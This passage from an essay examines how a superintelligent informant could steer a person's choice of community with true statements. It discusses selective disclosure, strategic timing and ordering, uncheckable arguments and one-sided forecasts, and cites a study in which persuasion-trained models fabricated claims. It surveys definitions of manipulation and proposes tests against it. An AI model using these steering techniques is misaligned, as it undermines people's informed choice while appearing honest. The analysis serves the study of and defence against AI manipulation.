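Ratings like this are common. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention schools that give coarse grades and agencies that score hospitals. An informant might not need a rating if it could find the right question to answer. Suppose the commune offers a choir to everyone the commune suits and to 3/7 of everyone else. Instead of giving a rating, the informant could tell her, accurately and in full, whether the commune offers her a choir.

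The method works only if Mara believes that the informant sticks to its rule. If the informant could give the favourable grade whenever it liked, it would give it to all 100 people, and Mara would ignore the grade. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) notes that a judge who faces a prosecutor with this freedom always acquits. A superintelligence could solve this problem by publishing its rule and letting others audit it. Such openness is usually a reason to trust an informant, but here it also makes the steering work.

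*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that an informant who makes true but vague statements can do as well as one who commits to a rule in advance, if cases vary by degree and the listener has only two options. Suppose the commune's fit for Mara is scored from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and it suits her better than home if the score is above 70. Whenever the score is at least 40, the informant tells her only that. This happens 60 per cent of the time, and in half of those cases the score is above 70, so she leaves home.

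The informant can't truthfully say "at least 40" when the score is 35. When the score is 90, it gains nothing by being more precise, since Mara is leaving anyway. The argument that silence reveals what a sender is hiding assumes that the listener responds to every small improvement in the news. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) points out that this often fails for someone with only a few options, such as a shopper choosing between two products. Mara can only stay or go, and she goes whether the commune scores 75 or 90.

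She can defend herself by assuming the worst that a vague statement allows. She would then treat "at least 40" as 40 and stay at home until the informant told her the score was above 70. Titova and Zhang's model also has an equilibrium in which the listener is this suspicious and the sender reveals everything. But a listener can only do this if she notices that the statement is vague, and a statement about something specific, such as a choir, doesn't sound vague.

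### Why picking a message means picking an outcome

The informants in these examples want Mara to leave. Giving the informant no such wish removes much of the danger, but if it can predict her well enough, a difficulty remains:

1. The informant can choose among several honest messages, and saying nothing is one of its options.
2. It knows which of them would lead Mara to leave and which would lead her to stay.
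3. It has to choose one.
4. So when it chooses a message, it knowingly chooses where she will live.

The thought experiment *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* describes an AI named Albert that tests presentations on its model of its programmers before showing them any. One version is transparent and the other is manipulative, so the better one is fairly easy to identify. But Mara's informant would often have two transparent versions; after one she would join the commune, and after the other she would stay home.

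For many people the message would make no difference. Suppose that of 1,000 members, 700 would stay and 200 would leave no matter what the informant honestly told them. The informant would then have power over only the remaining 100. These people would still weigh reasons and decide for themselves, but the informant would have settled the result beforehand by choosing what to tell them. It couldn't avoid this by keeping quiet, because they would be left with whatever their elders had told them, and the informant would know what they would do in that case.

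The natural reply is that foreseeing an outcome is different from intending it. A doctor who gives a dying patient morphine for pain may foresee that it will shorten her life without wanting it to. An informant could likewise answer Mara's question because she asked it, knowing she would then leave. One test is whether it would have given the same answer if it had predicted that she would stay. If so, it wasn't using the answer to get her to leave.

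This reply works well when there is an independent reason to give one particular message. If Mara asks whether people who leave may visit their parents and the answer is yes, the informant should say yes, whatever she then decides. The reply is weaker when two answers are equally true, clear and complete. The doctor has a reason to give morphine apart from hastening death, but the informant has no such independent reason to prefer one answer. If it chooses between them by predicting where she will live as a result, it is choosing her home for her. If it tosses a coin, it favours neither place, though it still knows that the coin will decide where she lives.

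We also hold people responsible for harm they foresee and could easily avoid. A factory owner who knows her smoke is making the neighbours ill can't excuse herself by saying she only meant to make steel. If an informant knows that its usual description of the journey frightens timid people into staying, it needs a better reason to keep using that description than that it didn't mean to frighten them.

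It may also be hard to say what a trained system intends. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in historical London trials, rewarding them almost entirely for raising another model's belief in the defendant's guilt. The trained models fabricated more than four times as many claims per case. But some legitimate techniques, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief. So even without any fabrication, the reward would still favour whichever true arguments moved the listener most. If developers rewarded an enforcer for keeping disputes rare, it might learn to choose messages that keep people at home, even if nobody could find such a plan in the system.

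The best answer to the argument from foresight is to give the informant a better aim than having no effect. It could try to bring Mara as close as possible to the beliefs she would hold if she knew all the relevant facts. In the case of the ten facts, she would then be at 50 per cent, so telling her only the five favourable ones would fail even though they are true. The two-grade rating also fails, because it leaves people at 50 per cent when full information would have given each of them a definite answer. The informant can use its foresight to meet this aim. If it predicts that Mara will take "shared property" to include her clothes, it can explain the phrase before she decides.

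This standard doesn't help where full information wouldn't settle the matter. L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience suggests that Mara may have to choose between the values she has now and those the commune would give her, and that she can't make this choice just by learning more facts. The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* raises the same difficulty for AI systems in general. Human goals are partly undetermined and open to influence, so it is hard to find a principled line between advising someone and manipulating them. When Mara's own goals don't settle the question, even a well-meaning informant has to choose its words, and that choice may determine her decision.

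### Order, words, measures and short lists

Such ties will come up constantly, because every description has to be in some order and some language. In a 2008 study, Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai looked at California ballots, on which the state orders names by a random alphabet. They found that candidates in nonpartisan races gained about three percentage points from being listed first. Most voters have at least heard something about the parties or the issues, but Mara might know nothing about any of the communities on her list, so the order could matter more to her.

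Farina and colleagues quote the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote in 1922 that a newspaper results from a series of choices about what to print, where to print it, and how much space and emphasis to give it. "There are no objective standards here," he concluded. An informant could at least randomise the order in which it describes communities, so that it favours none of them across all its listeners. But each listener would still hear only one order, and some would choose differently than if they had heard another.

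Wording can affect people's choices even when the figures are the same. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was chosen by 18 per cent of those told how many patients survived and 44 per cent of those told how many died, because the second wording made surgery's immediate risk stand out. If nine in ten newcomers to the commune keep in touch with their parents, the informant can also tell Mara that one in ten does not.

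Other words are harder to balance. Mara's elders say that people who leave have "fallen away", while the commune says that they have "come home". Her elders would object most to "moved", which sounds neutral but makes a change of faith sound like a change of address. If the informant used each community's own words for itself, Mara would be reading promotional material.

The choice of measures may affect her even more. Suppose surveys give Mara's home 30 out of 100 for personal freedom and 85 for belonging, and give the commune 80 and 40. If the informant weights the two equally, the commune scores higher, by 60 to 57.5. If it weights freedom at 40 per cent and belonging at 60, home scores higher, by 63 to 56. It could show the separate scores and let Mara weigh them, but it would still have chosen to measure these two things and not, say, kindness to the old. And her elders think the most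 important fact about any community is whether its members will be saved, which no survey can measure, so a comparison limited to measurable things leaves out their main argument for staying.

With thousands of communities, the informant also has to decide which ones to tell Mara about. Suppose there are 5,000, of which 50 would suit her better than home, and she has the patience to hear about ten. If the informant picks ten at random, it treats every community alike, but there is only about a 10 per cent chance that her list will include any of the 50. Listing the ten largest would favour places that are already popular, and listing the ten nearest would favour places much like home. The ten best matches would be most useful, but to find them the informant needs a theory of what makes a life good for her.

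In Farina and colleagues' model, the sender picks the best items from a pool but may show only a fixed number. The listener sometimes learns more when the pool grows a little, but she learns almost nothing once it is large enough. Requiring the sender to use every available slot doesn't help, because a sender with plenty of good items fills the slots anyway. Making every community answer the same questions would help more, but it can't produce the short list. To get that list, Mara would do better to say what she wants, see how the informant used her answer, and be able to ask for a different ten.

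### The list in Archipelago

In Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, UniGov's representative teaches children about the other communities and always lists the capital first. UniGov runs the capital, which the essay calls an "inoffensive, neutral option" for people who don't want to live anywhere in particular. The representative always ends the list with a reminder that anyone who can gather enough support may have a ship and found a new community.

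A government that puts its own city first and calls it neutral is recommending that city. The capital also has an advantage because it promises to admit anyone, while other communities may restrict immigration. UniGov may profit from some departures too. People who leave a high-tax community after it has paid for their education may owe extra taxes, and Alexander suggests that UniGov might keep the money so that nobody has to subsidise a community that oppressed them.

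It is also unclear which groups the capital is neutral between. The city takes in people from everywhere, and a resident can pray or not as she likes. Her neighbours will mostly think that is her own business. An atheist may feel that no way of life is being imposed, but Mara's elders would think the city treats devotion to God as just another personal interest.

In his own essay, Alexander concludes that "it's your free choice" is an inadequate answer to influences such as tobacco billboards, which force nobody to smoke but may still lead more people to do so, or the box of free doughnuts he couldn't resist at work. The same concern applies to a list of communities that every child in the world hears, because first place on it is very effective advertising.

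There is still a good case for mentioning the capital early. A girl who has to get away tonight needs to know of one place that will certainly take her in. UniGov could tell every child where to go if she is in danger, and then separately list the places to live, in random order, with the capital among them and not described as neutral. The reminder about founding a community helps anyone who finds nothing suitable on the list. But it also encourages children to think of communities as things that people design, which a church that traces its rules to God would dispute.

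The class also promises a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world". If Mara's teachers told her that outsiders kill people who leave the church, she could not choose freely while she believed it, and UniGov should correct the error. Her community may also be wrong about the age of the earth, but she can understand her right to leave without settling that question. Alexander wrote that liberalism needs a principle that doesn't let one philosophy judge the others, and a government that decides which beliefs count as brainwashing is judging them. UniGov would stay closer to its own principle if it corrected only errors about leaving and about what people would find if they left.

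### Neutral aims, neutral rules and neutral results

An informant is neutral in aim if it isn't trying to favour any community. It is neutral in procedure if it applies the same rule to all of them, and neutral in effect if its information doesn't change how many people choose each one. The American philosopher John Rawls drew similar distinctions in *Political Liberalism* (1993) and gave up on neutrality of effect as impracticable.

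A neutral effect on membership would also be undesirable as a goal for an informant. When the commune suited 30 people in 100 and nobody knew it, telling everyone the truth led those 30 to leave where they were. Silence had a neutral effect because nobody moved, but it left 30 people in the wrong place. Keeping membership numbers unchanged preserves whatever numbers resulted from what people knew before. By that standard, a community that had kept its members ignorant would have the strongest claim to protection from the truth.

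An informant can follow a neutral procedure, but more than one procedure is neutral. The informant could list communities alphabetically or at random, give each one 200 words, or make each answer the same 20 questions. All of these rules treat communities alike, but some communities would lose members under one rule whom they would keep under another. Equal space favors communities that are easy to describe. Asking every community whether women may own property embarrasses only some of them. A superintelligence could predict how many people would leave under each rule, choose the rule whose results it preferred, and then apply it equally to every community.

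Neutrality of aim rules out that kind of choice, which makes it the most important of the three. It is also the hardest to check from outside, though effects can serve as evidence. If two sets of questions would inform people equally well, and the enforcer always prefers the one that sends more people to its own capital, outsiders have good reason to doubt its motives. But if many people leave a harsh community after an accurate description of its alternatives, they most likely wanted to leave.

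### The communities with the most to lose

The same information would affect some communities more than others. A trading port whose residents already know about the rest of the world might lose hardly anyone after a new round of lessons, while Mara's church might lose a fifth of its young people. Her elders could reasonably ask how the policy can be neutral when they suffer nearly all of the harm.

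Nozick answered a similar complaint about the minimal state on pages 272 and 273 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. The state enforces contracts and forbids theft, and some people end up much richer than others, so it might seem to favor them. Nozick asks us to suppose that some men and no women are potential rapists. A ban on rape would then benefit women and restrict only men, but he says it would be absurd for potential rapists to call it sexist, because the ban is independently justified by people's right to control their own bodies. He concludes that a justified rule can affect people differently and still be neutral, provided that it exists for roughly the reasons that justify it and not for the sake of the unequal benefits.

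This defence also applies to the basic duty to inform. Mara needs to know that she may leave, how to do it, and which rules she accepts by staying, because otherwise her staying isn't consent. This reason doesn't depend on wanting her church to shrink. If a fifth of its young people leave once they know these things, the elders have lost members they had no right to keep through those members' ignorance.

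But the comparison with rapists is unfair to the elders in other respects. A potential rapist loses only the chance to do something he had no right to do. The elders have a legitimate interest in passing on their faith, and a lesson about other ways of life may also change the faith of people who stay, as Stolzenberg argued. So the defence is strongest for a short lesson limited to what consent requires, and it weakens as the lesson adds comparisons and recommendations that people could get by asking.

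The reason for informing people also doesn't justify any particular way of giving the lesson. Suppose two versions would inform Mara's age group equally well, but 5 per cent would leave after the first and 15 per cent after the second. The reason for informing people supports both equally, so it can't explain why the enforcer chose the second. If the enforcer has no other reason, the elders' complaint stands. Laws against theft rarely raise this problem, because their wording has little effect on who ends up rich.

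Nozick asks in brackets, but doesn't answer, how we should regard a rule that we could justify independently but that its supporters keep because of whom it benefits. An enforcer could be in this position if it gave children a lesson they were owed, but did so because it wanted a quarrelsome church to shrink. The children would still be entitled to the lesson, but the church's elders would have good grounds for demanding that someone else write it.

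Nozick's argument about power supports the same conclusion. On page 272 he writes that a minimal state is the least attractive target for people who want to use government for their own ends, because they would gain little by capturing it. An enforcer that only guards borders and exits would fit that description. If it also decided what every young person in the world heard about every community, it would be far more valuable to control, and each community would have a strong reason to try to capture it before its rivals did.

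## When does informing become manipulating?

Whatever an informant tells Mara about other communities may affect where she lives, so she can't complain merely because it influenced her, but she could if it manipulated her. Medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation, like a threat, can invalidate a patient's consent. If that is also true of membership, and the enforcer manipulated Mara into staying, the elders couldn't treat her staying as agreement to their rules.

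The philosopher Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation takes away people's autonomy, since manipulators normally leave the choice to their victims. But a surgeon who hides a risk also leaves the choice to the patient, and by Millum and Bromwich's reasoning he still gains illegitimate control over that choice.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which means openly influencing people through reasons and evidence they can assess. Manipulation is roughly wrongful influence that is neither of these, but an informant can't tell from this definition which of its messages would be wrongful. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the boundary between manipulation and rational persuasion contentious.

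### Four messages to Mara

Suppose the enforcer wants Mara to leave home because her church quarrels with its neighbours. It never lies, and it is considering four messages:

- A timed message. Mara's closest friend has just married and moved away. That evening, because loneliness will make Mara likeliest to leave, the enforcer tells her that members of the farming commune eat together every night, which is true.
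- An ordered list. The enforcer gives her a complete and accurate list of communities, in the order that makes her likeliest to leave. It doesn't explain the order.
- An uncheckable argument. The enforcer shows her an argument for leaving. Its premises are true and every step is valid, but she would need several lifetimes to check it, and the enforcer tells her so.
- A regret forecast. The enforcer tells her that if she stays, she will wish by the age of 40 that she had left. The forecast is accurate.

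### Getting past a person's reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Robert Noggle, 2018, revised March 2026) explains why "influence that bypasses reason" is a poor definition of manipulation, though many writers describe manipulation that way. The description appeals to them because manipulation differs from rational persuasion, and because it fits the imagined subliminal advertising that makes people buy a drink without thinking. If bypassing means that reasoning plays no part, the definition leaves out nearly all everyday manipulation, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it. If it means any influence that isn't strictly rational, the definition includes far too much. A smoker who sees a photograph of diseased lungs may learn nothing new from it and still quit, and few people would say that the photograph manipulated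 him.

Massimo Renzo suggested in 2025 that manipulators exploit reason instead of bypassing it. They intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons those people have, and they succeed only because their victims keep reasoning. This account fits a superintelligence much better than a comparison with subliminal advertising does. The timed message works because Mara infers from the shared meals that she would be less lonely at the commune. But Renzo's account needs a standard for which reasons she ought to respond to. Her elders would say that her strongest reason is the fate of her soul, and that almost anything the enforcer says about the shared meals distracts her from it.

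Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, writing about online technology in 2019, defined manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't consciously aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The definition is appealing because people can't examine or resist an influence they don't notice. It covers both the timed message and the ordered list.

Nagging is the best counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone ten times a day hides neither his method nor his aim, and most of us would still say he is manipulating his parents. If manipulation had to be hidden, an enforcer could openly pester Mara about the commune every morning until she left, and she could not accuse it of manipulating her.

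### Mistakes and carelessness

Under Noggle's own definition, from 1996, manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. Shakespeare's Iago makes Othello fall short of all three. The definition also explains how the enforcer can manipulate Mara with a true sentence. On the evening after her friend leaves, company at dinner seems more important to her than it will on any other day, and the enforcer relies on that.

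Nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail are also problems for this definition. Suppose Mara's mother says she will never speak to Mara again if Mara leaves, and means it. Mara understands her situation perfectly. In his 2025 book, Noggle therefore widened the definition to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake. He argues that pressure does this by getting people to act against their better judgement, as when a father gives in to his son's nagging and buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. But another father might decide that he would rather buy the phone than put up with a month of nagging. He makes no mistake, but his son has arguably still manipulated him.

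It also matters whose ideals the definition uses. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own ideals, so people who give bad advice in good faith aren't manipulators. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's approach the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept. It works well for ordinary advisers. But if the enforcer sincerely believed that Mara's fear of damnation was groundless, it could remove that fear by any method it liked, and by its own standards it would be correcting a faulty emotion. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, ask whether the mental state is objectively faulty. That would stop the enforcer from being its own judge, but somebody would have to decide whether God punishes people who leave.

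Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition resembles Noggle's, with two additions. The influence must act directly on the person's beliefs, desires or emotions, and it must make her fall short of the ideals for these in ways that are typically, or in this case probably, against her self-interest. A coach who makes a nervous runner slightly overconfident may therefore not be manipulating her. Because the second condition concerns the target's interests, an enforcer could manipulate Mara even if it gained nothing from her departure.

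The word "directly" makes Barnhill's definition vulnerable to a counterexample from Joel Rudinow. A man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward convinces a police officer that he is suicidal. The psychiatrist realizes he is lying, but the hospital's rules force her to admit him anyway. He has manipulated her without giving her any false beliefs. An enforcer could similarly quietly let the road to Mara's village fall into disrepair until life there became tiresome, while all her beliefs about the village stayed correct.

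The philosopher Michael Klenk (2022) defines manipulation as trying to get a result without caring whether the method shows the target any reason to go along with it. A manipulator may have no wish to mislead anyone. Nagging counts, since a child who keeps asking for a phone doesn't care whether repetition is a reason to buy one. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, adds that well-meant influence, such as an effort to improve someone's health, can still use manipulative means.

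Klenk's definition may be too broad. A woman who wears an expensive suit to a job interview probably hasn't asked herself whether the suit gives the employer any reason to hire her. Klenk could reply that she is manipulating the employer, but only in a trivial way. An informant would then need to know which kinds of manipulation are serious.

### Definitions for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Micah Carroll and colleagues reviewed earlier definitions and found that they drew on four elements: whether the system has an incentive to change people, intends to change them, does so covertly, and harms them. Carroll and colleagues call a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. Because of the "as if", their definition can be applied without settling whether a machine really has intentions.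 It also leaves out harm, so the enforcer couldn't defend the timed message by showing that Mara is happier at the commune. Openly pestering her would not count as manipulation, because it isn't covert.

Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues proposed in 2024 to separate the harm in the process of manipulation from the harm in its outcome. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues build on this distinction in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), arguing that the process always harms people because it fails to respect their ability to deliberate. The outcome is harmful only if the manipulation succeeds and the change is bad for them. If the timed message leads Mara to a commune that suits her, the enforcer has wronged her without leaving her worse off.

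The distinction helps with a hard case in Noggle's encyclopedia entry, in which a man manipulates a friend to keep her from going back to an abusive partner. He may be justified overall, but it would have been better to find another way. The distinction doesn't identify which processes are harmful, though. Akbulut and colleagues define those as processes that deliberately circumvent or weaken a person's capacity to reason, but it is still hard to say what counts as circumventing it.

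European law gives more weight to outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids certain manipulative uses of AI, and the European Commission published guidelines on it in February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
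3. The aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially. The techniques must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The resulting behaviour causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to those people, to someone else or to a group.

The guidelines also require a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, although a developer may escape the ban if the effect was incidental and the developer took suitable precautions. The rule can apply even when people know what the system is doing but can't resist it, so it might cover an enforcer that pestered Mara openly.

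A separate rule in Article 5 bans exploiting vulnerabilities that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it doesn't list loneliness. The rule might cover Mara's poverty or lack of schooling, but the enforcer exploits neither when it times its message to her friend's departure.

Because the law requires significant harm, it doesn't cover ordinary advertising. The guidelines would even let a music service detect its listeners' moods and choose songs to match, if it avoids playing them too much depressing music. But in a framework for utopia, this requirement would allow too much. Suppose the enforcer steers 10,000 people from one decent community to another, where they all do as well as before. It has decided where they live without significantly harming any of them. Their old community might claim harm as a group, but a court would first have to decide whether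 a community can be wronged by losing members.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI, Claude, to behave, defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass people's rational agency. It also forbids creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. Anthropic adds a practical disclosure test, under which Claude should suspect that it is manipulating someone if it is influencing them in a way that it "wouldn't feel comfortable sharing" or that it expects would upset them if they found out.

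The test is useful because manipulators usually depend on secrecy. If the enforcer told Mara, "I waited until you were lonely," the message would lose much of its power. Anthropic is right to present the test as a warning sign and not as a definition, because a shameless manipulator would pass the part about comfort. The teenager would readily tell his parents that he means to keep asking until he gets the phone, and hearing this would not upset them any further.

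### The verdicts

The table shows whether each message counts as manipulation under each definition, or raises a warning under the disclosure test.

| Definition or test | Timed message | Ordered list | Uncheckable argument | Regret forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Inducing a faulty mental state or mistake (Noggle) | Yes | Yes | Only if she trusts the enforcer too much | Only if she gives regret too much weight |
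| Hidden influence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a simpler argument would do | Yes, if it gives no grounds |
| Falling short of ideals, against her interest (Barnhill) | Probably | Unclear | No | No |
| Covert pursuit of an incentive (Carroll) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful process (El-Sayed) | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Article 5 of the EU AI Act | Only with significant harm | Only with significant harm | Probably not | Probably not |
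| Disclosure test | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The definitions mostly agree about the timed message and the ordered list because of the enforcer's reasons for choosing the time and the order. If Mara had asked for news of the commune that evening, the same message would have been an ordinary answer. If the enforcer had shuffled the list at random, Mara would have had no complaint about the order, even if it came out the same.

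An enforcer might defend itself by saying that it had to send the message at some time and put the list in some order. Defenders of "nudges", small changes in how someone presents a choice, often argue this way. Noggle's entry gives the counterexample of Jones, who is riding a crowded train to a job interview. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, and Jones uses this as cover to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse Jones for choosing whom to bump and when.

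Few of the definitions of manipulation cover the uncheckable argument or the regret forecast, although these may be harder for Mara to resist than the other messages. She can protect herself from the timed message by waiting a week and from the list by reading it in another order, but she has no comparable defence against an argument she can't follow.

The forecast is open and accurate, but it could still mislead Mara by being one-sided. Suppose she has a 60 per cent chance of regretting staying and a 70 per cent chance of regretting leaving. An enforcer that tells her only the first figure is telling the truth, but it steers her towards leaving, which she is more likely to regret. Under most of the definitions this would be manipulation, because the enforcer hides the fact that matters most.

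Making a forecast can also cause it to come true. Suppose Mara has a 40 per cent chance of regretting staying if nobody raises the subject. If the enforcer predicts regret, she takes every bad day as confirmation, and the chance rises to 60 per cent. The forecast "You will probably regret staying" is then accurate only because the enforcer made it. An honest informant would have to tell her both figures, or not raise the subject unless she asked.

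### When the informant is much more capable

These definitions were made mainly for influence between people of roughly similar ability, or for systems that their designers could study. Several are much less useful when the informant is far more capable than the listener.

Disclosing the method doesn't protect Mara if she can't understand it. Suppose she asks why the list is in this order, and the enforcer hands over the entire calculation. She learns nothing, even though it has hidden nothing from her. If it summarises the calculation instead, it can predict which honest summary would leave her calm. It could therefore be comfortable sharing its methods, because sharing them would change nothing. Anthropic expects the line between manipulation and respectful influence to matter more as AI systems' advantages over people in knowledge and reasoning grow. interface's *Position Statement* on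 the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act likewise argues that disclosure alone doesn't protect people enough from AI persuasion.

A narrower disclosure would help Mara more. She can't follow the calculation, but she can understand "if I had put the list in another order, you would have stayed." From that she learns how easily her decision could have changed, and that she might want to think again. She still has to trust the prediction, though outsiders could test predictions of this kind by showing groups of similar people the same list in different orders.

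Defining manipulation as hidden influence also fails because it covers too much. Mara couldn't easily tell why a superintelligence chose one word over another or paused before answering, so nearly everything it told her would influence her in some way she couldn't detect. If all of that were manipulation, the superintelligence could avoid manipulating her only by not talking to her, and we could no longer use the word to tell good informants from bad ones.

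As we saw with the argument from foresight, an informant that predicts every effect of what it says can look much the same whether or not it is aiming at those effects. This makes tests of intention harder to apply. Noggle's encyclopedia entry describes an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps the ones that make visitors do what its owner wants. It may settle on tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers would deny that this is manipulation, and others would call it "manipulation-like". Marcia Baron has argued that even human manipulators need not know what they are doing, because they may only want a result and be reckless about how they get it.

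Klenk's idea of carelessness is easier to apply to a superintelligence. People can be careless because they haven't thought about whether they are giving someone a good reason, but a superintelligence that predicts Mara in detail always knows whether it is. If its message sways her without showing her a reason, it can't claim that it hadn't considered this. Overseers would still have to find out whether that knowledge affected what it sent.

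Definitions of manipulation based on mistakes hold up best when a superintelligence does the telling, because they concern Mara's mind rather than the enforcer's. Overseers can compare her beliefs about the commune with the facts without understanding how the enforcer works. Her priorities are harder to judge, but overseers can compare them with what she says on an ordinary day, without having to settle whether her religion is true. Suppose she usually gives belonging 60 per cent of the weight in her decision and freedom 40. If a message timed for a lonely evening leads her to decide to leave as though only belonging counted, it has distorted her choice by her own standard.

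The EU's rule avoids some of the problems with intention because an effect is enough, even if unintended. But the rule compares Mara's decision with the one she would otherwise have made, and when a superintelligent informant is always available, it may not be obvious what that other decision would be. It would depend on what the informant told her instead, or on its decision to stay silent.

The required causal link is also hard to prove when the enforcer influences each person only slightly. If the enforcer raised each member's chance of leaving by two percentage points, about 20,000 extra people would leave a community of a million, but hardly any of them could show that the enforcer was the reason. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue for measuring small effects in experiments because minor harm to individuals may add up to serious harm to a society.

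If Mara can't check an argument, a sound one looks the same to her as an unsound one, so its soundness can't be what convinces her. She accepts the conclusion because the enforcer vouches for it, and she would have accepted a clever fraud for the same reason. However good its logic, the argument isn't rational persuasion, because she can't assess its reasons. But the enforcer isn't necessarily manipulating her, since people reasonably accept much of what they believe on trust.

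### What makes it safe to trust an expert

Mara would let a surgeon operate on her without being able to check the surgeon's reasoning, and nobody would say the surgeon had manipulated her. In discussing AI advice, Anthropic argues that people rightly rely on a good doctor or an encyclopedia even when they can't verify what it tells them, provided the source is reliable and they would trust it less if it weren't. If this is right, Mara needs to assess the enforcer rather than its argument.

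This is a good reply, and any plausible rule for informants has to allow for it. If the enforcer couldn't tell Mara anything she can't check, it couldn't warn her about an epidemic at the commune until she knew enough biology to check the warning. But deferring to a surgeon is fairly safe for reasons that may not apply to a superintelligence.

Patients recover or they don't, and other people can see which. A record like this can support a great deal of trust. If Mara's neighbours checked 1,000 of the enforcer's answers and found no errors, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of its answers were wrong. If the true rate were 3 in 1,000, the chance of finding no errors would be only

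0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

However, this calculation assumes that the checked answers are a fair sample of all the superintelligence's answers. A superintelligence could probably tell which answers anyone would check. It might be right about every harvest for a decade and still mislead Mara about the commune. The regret forecast is especially hard to check, because she would have to wait about 20 years and would never find out how the other choice would have turned out.

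Surgeons also work among other surgeons, who can read the same scan and say when a colleague is wrong. A patient who can't judge surgery can still notice that two surgeons disagree. This is another reason to keep several capable informants from different makers, since Mara couldn't tell a mistake from a deliberate deception if she had only one.

Finally, patients defer to surgeons only on limited questions. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation gives him an 80 per cent chance of walking again and a 1 per cent chance of paralysis. He may ask her what she would do, but her training doesn't qualify her to say how much he should value walking. But somewhere in its thousands of steps, the enforcer's argument combines claims about the commune's finances with claims about what makes a life good for Mara, and concludes that she should leave.

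An honest informant could tell a member that the commune will very probably remain solvent for 30 years, add that she has to take its word for this, and let other informants dispute it. She could then decide how much solvency matters to her. Giving her the full argument as well would do no harm if she wanted to show it to someone, but the informant shouldn't present it as proof, because a long argument mainly makes the conclusion look more certain to someone who can't follow it.

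The hardest part of the reply concerns questions of value. Some religious people defer to others about how to live, and Mara's elders expect her to do the same. If she may take a priest's word about what makes a life good, she may also take a superintelligence's, as long as she has chosen it for that purpose and can stop. But nobody has to go to a priest to find out which communities exist. If the enforcer is both her main source of facts and her moral guide, she has no independent basis for judging whether its guidance is any good.

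### Tests that an informant could meet

None of these definitions covers every case, and perhaps none could. Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen have each argued that manipulation has no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. But Barnhill points out that for many practical purposes people can skip the definition, identify the feature of an influence that troubles them, and ask whether that feature is wrong. Similarly, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation that relies on an approximate definition.

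The rules for an informant could do the same. These five requirements come from the parts of the definitions that hold up when the informant is much more capable than its listener:

1. The informant chooses what to say, when and in what order for reasons that don't depend on where Mara would then decide to live.
2. The message makes her beliefs about the facts more accurate, and she doesn't decide while it has temporarily distorted her priorities.
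3. If she asks, the informant tells her whether another equally honest message would have changed her decision.
4. When she can't follow its reasons, the informant gives her factual conclusions, says that they rest on its word, and leaves other informants free to dispute them.
5. Once she has declined to discuss a subject, the informant doesn't keep raising it.

The timed message and the ordered list break the first requirement. The uncheckable argument breaks the fourth unless the enforcer reduces it to factual conclusions. The regret forecast can meet all five if the enforcer also forecasts how she would feel about leaving, tells her how hearing a forecast might affect her, and doesn't offer the forecast merely because it would sway her.

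The second requirement is worst at detecting the most thorough manipulation. If a message converts Mara permanently, her new priorities will look just as settled in a year as her old ones did. Judging by her old priorities instead would mean that no honest argument could legitimately change what she cares about. Noggle's ideals don't resolve this, because people disagree about whether her ideals were better before or after the change.

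Mara could avoid part of the problem by giving instructions in advance. On an ordinary day, she could tell the informant when she wants to hear about other communities, whether it may try to change what she values, and whose forecasts she is willing to hear. She might ask for news of the commune on her lonely evenings, because that is when she thinks most honestly about her life at home. The enforcer would then be following her instructions if it sent the same message about the shared meals at the same hour.

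## What happens when people are told about their options?

Nobody has yet chosen a community on a superintelligence's advice, so the nearest evidence comes from people choosing jobs, neighbourhoods, medical treatments and investments, and from East Germans who could watch a freer country on television but had no legal right to move there. This evidence suggests that accurate information often corrects people's mistakes, sometimes with unexpected results, and that whoever provides the information may steer people even when trying not to.

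### Judging other jobs by your own

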